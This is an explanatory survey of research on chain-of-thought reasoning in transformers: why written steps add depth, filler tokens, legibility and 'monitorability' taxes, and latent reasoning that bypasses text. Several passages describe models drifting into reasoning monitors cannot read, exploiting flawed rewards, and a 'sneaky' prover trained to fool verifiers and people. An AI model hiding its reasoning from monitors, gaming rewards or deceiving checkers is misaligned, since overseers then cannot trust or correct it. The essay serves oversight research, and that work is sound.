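Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems. Three-layer networks that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on all four. Networks of up to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60 per cent. A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

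The networks that wrote steps might have done better simply because worked solutions contain more information to learn from than bare answers do. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a third group of networks to predict the intermediate results as well as the answer, but never let them read those results back. When the task was rearranging five objects, only the networks that wrote the steps did well. Those without written steps mostly stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Adding up numbers and keeping the remainder splits easily into parallel parts, and shallow networks in the third group could do this at reasonable lengths without writing anything.

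### Connecting facts that never appear together

The depth argument explains how a transformer can use written steps, but not why a model that has only learned to predict human text would write useful ones. Part of the reason is that textbooks, proofs and forum answers are full of worked steps, and a model that predicts such text well has learned how one step follows from another. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose another reason, that any one piece of text covers only a few closely related things.

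Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital but probably doesn't describe its climate, which is covered on the page on Paris. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use what it learned from the page on Paris.

The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose a wet spring (A) affects whether a ferry runs (C) only by raising the river (B). With invented figures, a wet spring makes the river high 90 per cent of the time, and the operator cancels the ferry on 80 per cent of days when the river is high and 10 per cent when it isn't. Then

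P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that has read about springs and rivers, and about rivers and ferries, can reach this number through B. If it has never read about springs and ferries together, its direct guess will tend to be the operator's overall cancellation rate, which might be 30 per cent. Prystawski and colleagues proved that for simple chains like this, under certain assumptions about training, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than guessing directly.

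The researchers tested this on artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from a world. Most samples contained only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The model's estimates for those pairs were much better when it first generated values for other variables, and it did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers chose them. Generating values for irrelevant variables didn't help.

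The gain from intermediate steps disappeared when the training samples contained nearly all the variables at once. The steps were also unnecessary for strongly related pairs that the model had often seen together. But direct prediction learned from complete samples took more than three times as much training to match the model that learned from small clusters and reasoned through the variables in between.

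In 2022, Lin worried that a model might not combine what it knows about two distant subjects. In these small worlds, the model combined what it knew about two distant variables by writing intermediate steps. This only worked when a chain of familiar links connected the two variables, and real subjects are much less tidy than 100 yes-or-no variables.

### Do the words matter?

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which the model reads back, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands when reading those tokens as English. On this view, the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and their English meaning may be a poor guide to what they do. In the cups example, a model could write colours instead of numbers if it had learned which colour stood for which position.

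A more extreme test is to replace the reasoning with tokens that carry no information. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer to produce a row of dots before its answer. In a task called 3SUM, the network received a list of short strings of digits and had to determine whether any three of them added up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. With 12 strings, the network scored 66 per cent without dots, which was close to chance, and 100 per cent with them.

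The dots help because the network computes something at each one. Twelve strings form 220 groups of three but only 66 pairs. The network can add up one pair at each dot, all in parallel, and in the next layer look for a third string that completes the pair.

But the dots only let the network do more work in parallel. They don't add depth, because they are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't bring a result back to the first layer as a written step does. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many dots is still confined to TC⁰, although the dots probably let it solve more of the problems in that class.

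The network was also hard to train. It learned to use the dots only when its training data included written solutions made up of independent sums. When it trained on dots alone, it scored about 71 per cent on slightly longer lists, no better than without them. Training on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, didn't work either. Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from such filler. Pfau and colleagues expected future models to benefit if their training data contained enough problems and solutions that split into parallel parts.

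Newer models do benefit, without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite results by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on Gemini and Claude models. Counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts from 18 to 34 per cent. Brauer and colleagues then tested two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by placing dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer:

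| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without and with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54, 72 | – |
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21, 24 | 27, 36 |
| Give the last letter of a name the model must first work out | 61, 70 | 69, 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31, 61 | 18, 36 |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The gains levelled off as the filler got longer, and very long filler lowered accuracy. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

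Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the models computed while reading the filler. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts a network's internal numbers at a given layer into the token they most resemble. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number showed up early in the dots, the second later, and their sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still showed up but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

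To check whether the answer depended on this hidden work, they ran the model on two questions and copied its stored internal numbers for the filler from one run to the other. In tests on 500 pairs of single-fact questions, with 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question they copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13 per cent of cases.

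On the equations, they compared this hidden work with ordinary written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The depth argument predicts this, because the equations formed a chain of only a few steps, short enough for the model's layers, and the dots gave the model more positions in which to work through them.

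The most surprising evidence that readable content may not matter comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving the path, some models wrote a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, explores the maze cell by cell. For other models, the researchers shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the correct path but with the search record of a different maze. These are the scores on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on:

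| Training text before the path | Mazes without loops (%) | Cave-like grids with loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| Search record of the same maze | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Search record of a different maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The irrelevant records worked at least as well as the correct ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed the two kinds, accuracy fell with a modest share of irrelevant records and recovered as that share approached 100 per cent. They concluded that the records' consistency mattered more than their meaning. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. This raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records of cave-like grids from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

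The irrelevant records probably did not hold the state of the search, because in training they had nothing to do with the maze. They may have worked like Pfau's dots by giving the network more positions to compute at, or made training easier in some other way. The models also wrote the path one move at a time, so even a model with no search record could use its earlier moves. These were small networks trained on a single task, but Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after further training an 8-billion-parameter language model.

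Prystawski and colleagues found instead that irrelevant steps gave no benefit, but they hadn't trained their model to produce such steps before an answer. Wei and colleagues had also found in 2022 that a model did no better when it wrote only dots before answering than when it answered directly. Together, the experiments suggest that meaningless tokens can help by giving a model more computation, especially after suitable training, but that a long calculation in which each step depends on the last needs tokens that record intermediate results. Those tokens don't have to mean anything to a person. Models probably write their reasoning in English mainly because they learned to reason from text that people wrote.

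### The rival that critics had in mind

Before 2023, critics usually assumed that a system could already reason well in its internal states. Under that assumption, having to put the reasoning into words could only hurt its performance. Lin's example was an editor who can cut a paragraph much faster than explain the cut. Ought similarly observed that requiring every part of a system to keep its meaning can't raise the best score the system can reach.

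For a transformer, written text has the opposite effect, because it adds to what the model can compute. In the notation of Li and colleagues, where CoT(T) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with T written steps,

CoT(0) ⊆ CoT(T)

because a network can always ignore what it has written. A model can still use the text badly, as GPT-4o did when it looked for a general rule instead of learning the licence plates, and longer answers cost more. But the best possible accuracy can't fall.

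Ought's inequality and this one are both correct, but they compare readable reasoning with different alternatives. Ought's alternative can do the same computation in any form. The leading models from 2022 to 2025 had no such alternative, because hidden reasoning in a standard transformer is shallow. Transformers became popular partly because they can process every token of a training text at the same time, which is possible only because the first layer at one token doesn't need the output of the last layer at the previous token. A bigger model could recognise and remember more in a single pass, but any chain of computation with more steps than the model had layers still had to go through the text.

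Lanham's 2022 suggestion of trading layers for written steps came close to this point. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, three-layer networks that wrote out their steps easily beat five-layer networks that didn't, though on tasks chosen because they need depth. The same reasoning helps explain why written steps improved arithmetic so much but made face recognition worse. A single pass is enough to compare two faces, and a verbal description leaves out most of what distinguishes them.

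The argument from intuition was partly right. Each forward pass is about as opaque as one of Ramanujan's flashes of insight, and writing out the reasoning doesn't show what happens inside it. But the critics missed that a model could take thousands of these opaque steps in a row, writing down the result of each and building on it. A person can see those results but not how the model got them, which is much less than the critics thought an overseer would need.

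Each written token also carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a large model's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. A network that sent those numbers through its layers again, as looped transformers do, could gain depth without putting its intermediate results into words. Such a network is much closer to the alternative the critics had in mind, and readable reasoning's advantage over models that have to answer at once is no evidence that it would beat this kind of network too.

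## What does it cost to keep the written reasoning readable?

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in plain English. The large gains from chain of thought therefore don't show what readability costs. To find that out, someone has to compare two models that both write out their reasoning, only one of which has to keep it readable. The difference from a model that writes nothing then splits into two parts:

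score with readable steps − score with no steps = gain from writing steps − price of keeping them readable

In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, isolating the subquestions lost two-thirds of the gain from writing freely. Other ways of keeping reasoning readable have other drawbacks, which may include lower accuracy, more computation or more human labour.

### Keeping to one language

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on outcomes alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought and was often hard to read. Its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. For R1, the more polished version, the researchers started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they also added a reward for keeping to one language:

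language reward = words in the intended language ÷ all words in the reasoning

A chain of thought with 300 stray words out of 2,000 earns a reward of 0.85. Removing every stray word would add only 0.15, so if a correct answer earns 1, getting the answer right still increases the reward far more.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. The researchers accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

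This was a test on one small model. The scores of the full-sized models at different stages look like a way to check it:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Chinese olympiad problems (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 after imitating readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
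| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

After it was trained to imitate readable examples, R1 scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME, a gap the researchers attributed to the small number of examples. Later training fully closed the gap on AIME but not on the olympiad or science questions. None of these gaps shows the effect of readability alone, because the two models differed in many other ways. For example, R1 also trained on writing and general questions, and late in its training R1-Zero could write responses twice as long as R1 could in its first round of reinforcement learning.

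The loss of accuracy also depends on which language the reader needs. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was rewarded for staying in the language of the question. Without that reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied the same drift systematically and found that reinforcement learning pushed the reasoning back towards the language that dominated the model's original training text. An overseer who reads English may therefore lose no accuracy by requiring a consistent language, while one who needs a less common language loses some.

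Counting words is also a weak test of readability. "Shift ten across," in the example of Ben's weekend bill, would earn the full reward.

### Text that stops making sense

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models for a more serious kind of drift. Outcome-based training often made the reasoning hard for people and AI monitors to follow, although the final answers remained readable. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. Reasoning was less readable on harder questions, where an overseer would most want to follow it. When Jozdien made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent.

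That figure shows that the model was using the unreadable parts, but it probably overstates how much performance a model would lose if its reasoning were kept readable. Deleting passages that a model has learned to rely on is different from training it to write clearer ones. The deletion also shortens the text, and Pfau's experiments with dots showed that even meaningless tokens can let a network do more useful computation.

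Jozdien also sampled repeated answers to the same questions and found no correlation between how readable the reasoning was and how often it led to the right answer. Lin had predicted in 2022 that reasoning would drift away from ordinary language because denser text works better. The drift happened, but if the unreadable text worked better, the less readable attempts should have been right more often. Some of the strange text may instead be left over from training and simply not lower the score.

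OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, also produced gibberish in its chain of thought, according to *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a review of how developers train models with downloadable weights. The review concludes that models still mostly reason in a way people can understand in the situations that matter.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A stricter requirement is that a less capable reader should be able to tell whether a solution is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to meet it on grade-school mathematics problems. They repeated these steps over several rounds:

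1. A small model, the verifier, studies solutions to problems with known answers and learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes new solutions. The researchers tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky."
3. In the helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
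4. The next verifier learns from a mixture of solutions from all the rounds so far.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting solutions just because they look tidy. Ideally, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the game with training the prover only to get the right answer. That produced the most accurate model, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. In the game, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though the prover was trained only to convince another model. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, so the training had made that prover better at deceiving people too.

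The model trained in the prover-verifier game to explain its answers clearly was less accurate than the one trained only on correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the first model's accuracy at 60 per cent and the second's at 80 per cent. On those figures, requiring clear explanations doubled the share of wrong answers, from 20 to 40 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and report that later rounds of training recovered part of it.

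Kim and Lee thought the tax came from asking one model to do two jobs in the same text, finding the answer and presenting it clearly. They gave the jobs to two models. A solver trained only to get the right answer, and then a translator learned to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. Both were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

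| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| One model doing both jobs, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss of accuracy practically disappeared. The system still needs more computation because it writes everything twice. If the translation is as long as the solution, R is about 2. Kim and Lee noticed that translations generally became shorter and better structured as training went on, which would lower R.

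The researchers didn't test whether people could check the translations. They also point out that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its checkable solution, which may have been another main cause of its low score. If so, part of the legibility tax comes from giving the model no room for rough work, just as a student who has to hand in every line of working, with no scrap paper, will either write worse working or get fewer answers right.

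The translation gives an overseer a reason to believe the answer, but it doesn't show how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction and use "legible" to mean only that a reader can verify the solution. In Christiano's similar answer about Ramanujan, other people check the result and nobody has to explain the hunch. A clear proof written afterwards may be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a bad plan.

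### Marking the steps

The main drawback of using process supervision to keep reasoning readable is the extra labour. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared it with outcome-based training on grade-school mathematics. Models trained by the two methods got about as many final answers wrong, and outcome-based training needed less labelling. But to reason correctly on the way to the answer, models needed feedback on their steps, or feedback from a scorer that had learned to imitate it. With such feedback, 3.4 per cent of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best earlier system.

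Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found an outright gain in accuracy on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They had a model write many solutions to each problem and used a trained scorer to choose one. A scorer trained on people's marks for individual steps chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for one trained only on final answers. They called this gain a negative alignment tax. Both scorers chose from the same number of solutions, so the extra accuracy took no extra computation when answering. However, people had to mark about 800,000 steps, which would take over 4,400 hours at an assumed 20 seconds each.

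Two years later, DeepSeek's researchers tried step-level scorers while building R1 and set them aside. Besides the tendency of models to exploit such scorers, *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to determine whether a step is right. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label enough of them.
3. Retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process.

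This is consistent with Lightman's result, because the researchers agreed that step-level scorers are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them. But they found that when a model trains against the scorers for thousands of rounds, the scorers add too little to justify the computation. Outcome-based training won here, as Ought had feared it might, and the reasons included the cost of labels and a weakness of the scorers as well as performance.

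### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A developer can also buy more informative reasoning by choosing a different model. OpenAI studied this in December 2025 using "monitorability," which is how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint, from what the model writes. The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags × share of cases without it that the monitor clears

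A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cases it should flag and clears 80 per cent of those it shouldn't scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied about a hundredfold, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy equally capable models were to monitor. A small model reasoning at length could match a large model reasoning briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

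OpenAI calls the price of making this switch a "monitorability tax." The term covers two different comparisons, which an invented example can separate:

| Choice | Compute per token | Tokens written | Total compute | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 70 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 73 |

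A developer who runs the large model briefly can switch to the small one and keep the same score by using twice the compute, so R is 2. A developer who already planned to use 20,000 units would instead lose three points by switching. The same choice can therefore appear as a doubling of compute or a small loss of performance. OpenAI found a small loss of performance and a large gain in monitorability.

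The comparison leaves out waiting time. If the small model writes 100 tokens a second and the large one 50, the small model takes 100 seconds to answer and the large one, with its shorter reasoning, takes 20. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so chance may account for some of the differences. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

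Developers can spend extra compute on only some answers by asking follow-up questions about those answers. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with their original reasoning still in context. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when that reasoning was brief. Most of the benefit came from their reasoning about the follow-up rather than from their replies. If a follow-up takes as much compute as the original response and a developer asks about one response in 20, R is 1.05. OpenAI had tried only a few kinds of question and called the results preliminary.

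Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had used the term "monitorability tax" more broadly, to mean whatever developers give up by not training hard on the chain of thought itself.

### Improvements that come with ordinary training

Outcome-based training doesn't always make reasoning harder to follow. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of task, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. In most of their tests, they put a hint in the question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had affected the answer. These are the average gains in monitorability, on the same scale from 0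 to 1:

| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Developers would do most of this training anyway to make the models more capable, so the early gains in monitorability take no extra effort. The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Xiong and colleagues took the best result from the first 300 steps. They were also only weakly related to improvements in ability. Models that improved at their tasks often became no easier to monitor, and in some areas became harder.

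Further gains required more training. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of task, then for 600 steps on instructions alone, for a total of 1,200 steps instead of 800. The larger model's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without any instruction training, and the smaller model's was 0.566, compared with 0.420. Training the smaller model on instructions alone also made it noticeably worse at other tasks.

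Xiong and colleagues also found a direct trade-off between performance and monitorability when they allowed longer responses during training. Raising the smaller model's limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved its performance on mathematics training but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor concerns how long a model thinks after training, so both results can be true. A model trained under a tight limit may write more compactly, and then reveal more when it has more room.

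Some of the improvement may not be what an overseer wants. In the more monitorable models, the answer depended more on the question and often less on the reasoning. Such models could score higher on a test that uses hints in the question even if their reasoning had no more influence on the answer. Xiong and colleagues checked for this by changing the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. The results agreed well with the hint-based test for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one.

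### Paying for reasoning that explains the answer

Written reasoning can be easy to read and still leave out what matters. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had another model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it accounted for the answer). Every model they trained for their three main tasks scored above 3.9 on legibility, but coverage on programming was only 0.81 after training on task rewards alone.

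They therefore rewarded reasoning for being informative. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt earns more if its answer follows from its own reasoning better than from the reasoning in the group as a whole:

information = log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log [average of P(answer | reasoning) over the 16 attempts]

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts. The difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39. If the answer's probability is 0.8 whichever reasoning precedes it, the difference is zero, because the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues then adjusted for the answer's length and capped the reward so that it wouldn't overwhelm the reward for doing the task. The method doesn't require human labeling, the main expense of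 process supervision.

They tested this mostly on models with 7 billion parameters, on tasks with a deliberate or natural flaw in the reward. The programming reward, for example, counted only two of three tests, so a program could earn full marks without solving the problem. Some models also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The resulting coverage scores were:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Formal statements of theorems |
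|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The informative reward also made the models exploit the flaws much less often. So when developers can't specify a task perfectly, more informative reasoning can go together with better work, and keeping the reasoning readable may be a net advantage.

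Anwar and colleagues looked for a loss of performance when the reward had no flaw. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on all three programming tests, with no reward for satisfying a monitor. Adding the informative reward could lower the share of programs that passed, though careful tuning mostly removed the loss. In other programming runs, setting the cap too high made the small model's reasoning very simple, and the model often failed to write any code. The informative reward gave the 3-billion-parameter model the shortest reasoning of any reward they tried, but it made the 7-billion-parameter model write much more, partly because the researchers had used different caps.

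The largest model they trained was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on the GPQA science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, it reached 81.6 per cent accuracy with the informative reward and 91.4 per cent without it. Coverage was practically the same, at 3.81 and 3.82, so accuracy was almost ten points lower with the reward and coverage was no better. But under a prompt that explained how the reward worked, accuracy was 90.0 per cent with the reward and 89.8 without it. If the reward itself lowered accuracy by ten points, describing it in the prompt should not remove the loss, so much of the gap may be chance variation between training runs. Coverage had little room to improve because the model already accounted for its answers almost completely.

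## Do models now do better by reasoning without text?

Models mostly do not do better by reasoning without text yet. Small networks have beaten written reasoning on a few puzzles by keeping intermediate results in their internal states, but the leading models of late 2026 still write long chains of thought and need them for hard problems. These models can do more than earlier ones before they write anything, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a design that adds to this ability. Before 2023, critics had in mind a rival system that thinks well without words, and such a system is now less hypothetical than it was then.

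### Two ways to think without writing

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a model does in its internal numerical states without writing it out as text. Every forward pass includes a little of it. Designers can add more by feeding the network's final state back in as input or by running some of its layers several times.

In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, introduced in 2024, the model takes its internal state, the whole list of numbers from the end of one pass, as its next input without turning it into a token. It does this for a fixed number of passes and then goes back to writing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls this kind of loop "neuralese recurrence" because it passes along the internal state instead of words.

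The researchers tried Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after training it on each task. One task was GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. Another was a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, in which the model had to find the chain of statements that linked a name to one of two categories. The steps in this table include the tokens of the answer:

| Method | Word problems (%) | Steps | Logic puzzles (%) | Steps |
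|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5 | 2 | 76.7 | 8 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 25 | 77.5 | 49 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8 | 97.0 | 14 |

On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning scored much higher than written reasoning and took less than a third of the steps. A written step commits the model to one branch of the puzzle, while a list of numbers can represent several branches at once and let the model drop the bad ones later. On the word problems, written reasoning scored higher, but it used three times as many steps, so the two weren't compared at equal compute. R, the readable system's compute divided by its rival's, was infinite at a score of 97 per cent on the puzzles, which written reasoning never reached, and zero at 42.9 per cent on the word problems, which Coconut never reached.

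The other design is the looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with four layers that runs its second and third layers three times. The data goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so four layers do the work of eight. Huginn, a research model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, did this on a larger scale. It had two layers to take in the text, four to loop, and two to produce the output, so 32 loops gave it an effective depth of

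2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with few or many, and its performance improved with more loops. According to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, it ran up to 64 loops in tests, which would be 260 layers. Ouro, a looped model from the Chinese company ByteDance, also learned to stop early on easy inputs, and it outperformed larger standard transformers trained on the same data.

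These results show that looping improves performance per parameter. They are much weaker evidence that looping beats writing, because a looped model can write too, and each loop uses computation that could have gone into more text. Suppose a developer has enough compute to run 240,000 layers per answer. A 120-layer model could write 2,000 tokens, while one that loops to run 240 layers per token could write 1,000. Which does better depends on whether the problem needs better tokens or more of them. Astral Codex Ten argues that there must be a best balance for any compute budget, and that OpenAI probably found it at a small number of loops.

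A loop also adds less than a new layer would. A new layer has its own parameters, which can store more knowledge, whereas a repeated layer applies the same knowledge again. When Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's Fable model to estimate the difference, it estimated a gain of 0.03 of a model generation from doubling a network's depth with loops and about 0.25 from doubling it with new layers. These are a language model's guesses, and they varied widely with the type of task, but it is plausible that new layers add more.

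### Why training has been harder

Even if loops are useful, no developer lets a model loop until it has solved the whole problem and then write only the answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because models learned to reason in text by reading people who reasoned in text. No comparable collection of good internal states exists for them to learn from.

Coconut avoided this problem by first training the model to write out all the steps, then replacing the written steps with latent ones, one at a time, starting with the first. The model had to learn the steps as text first. When the researchers left out the gradual replacement, accuracy on the word problems fell to 14.4 per cent, slightly below the score for answering at once.

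Training speed is another obstacle. A model that takes its own final state as input has to finish one pass before it can begin the next, so it can't train on every token of a text at once. Looping within a single token avoids most of this delay, because all the tokens can go through the first loop together, then the second. That is probably one reason looping reached a leading model first. Looping still adds computation to training, since each adjustment to the network has to account for its effect in every loop. Huginn's developers limited this by tracing those effects through only the last eight loops.

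Reinforcement learning also suits text. DeepSeek's method compared 16 responses to each question, and the responses differed because the model picked each token partly at random. Latent reasoning feeds the model's internal state straight back into the network without a random choice, so the same question leads to the same reasoning every time unless developers add variation another way.

### Measuring what a model can do silently

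No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing any reasoning. Researchers now express it as a time horizon, a measure that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced for tasks in general. They collect tasks, find out how long each takes a person, and record how often the model succeeds. A curve fitted to the results shows the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time:

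P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is three minutes and b is 1, the model gets 75 per cent of one-minute tasks right and 25 per cent of nine-minute tasks.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* applied this to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the median participant in the AIME competition would take on each problem, and the post says that timing real people would be better. If all the estimates were double the true times, the horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but its doubling time would stay the same.

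In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes, with 50 per cent reliability and no written reasoning. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

A more recent estimate is much higher. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted by the LessWrong writer draganover on 5 December 2026, collects evidence on how the ability to reason without text grows. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, gives a horizon of 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes, and says the trend would reach an hour during 2027. The figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand and comes from an automated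 website. If it is right, the horizon has doubled about three times from the earlier 3 minutes, or a little over twice at the bottom of the range. Three doublings would take about three years at one doubling a year. Either growth has sped up a lot or the two estimates rest on tests that aren't comparable, and an unreleased model would also be ahead of the public ones.

Contamination could inflate any of these numbers. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions and answers were in the model's training text. This distorts a test of silent reasoning more than most other tests, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to reason. For example, the model with a three-minute horizon should get about 23 per cent of ten-minute questions right. If it had memorised a fifth of them, it would get about 38 per cent right, and its horizon, estimated from those questions alone, would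 be more than six minutes. Larger models also memorise more, so contamination could steepen the trend as well as raise the level. New questions, or old ones with the numbers changed, would reduce the problem.

Barlark reports that public interfaces don't always let a tester switch reasoning off. draganover therefore excluded any Claude model that reasoned anyway on more than 10 per cent of samples, and otherwise marked a sample wrong if a model reasoned on it. The models might have answered some of those samples correctly without reasoning, so the scores of the remaining Claude models may be slightly too low.

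### Better prediction, more silent reasoning

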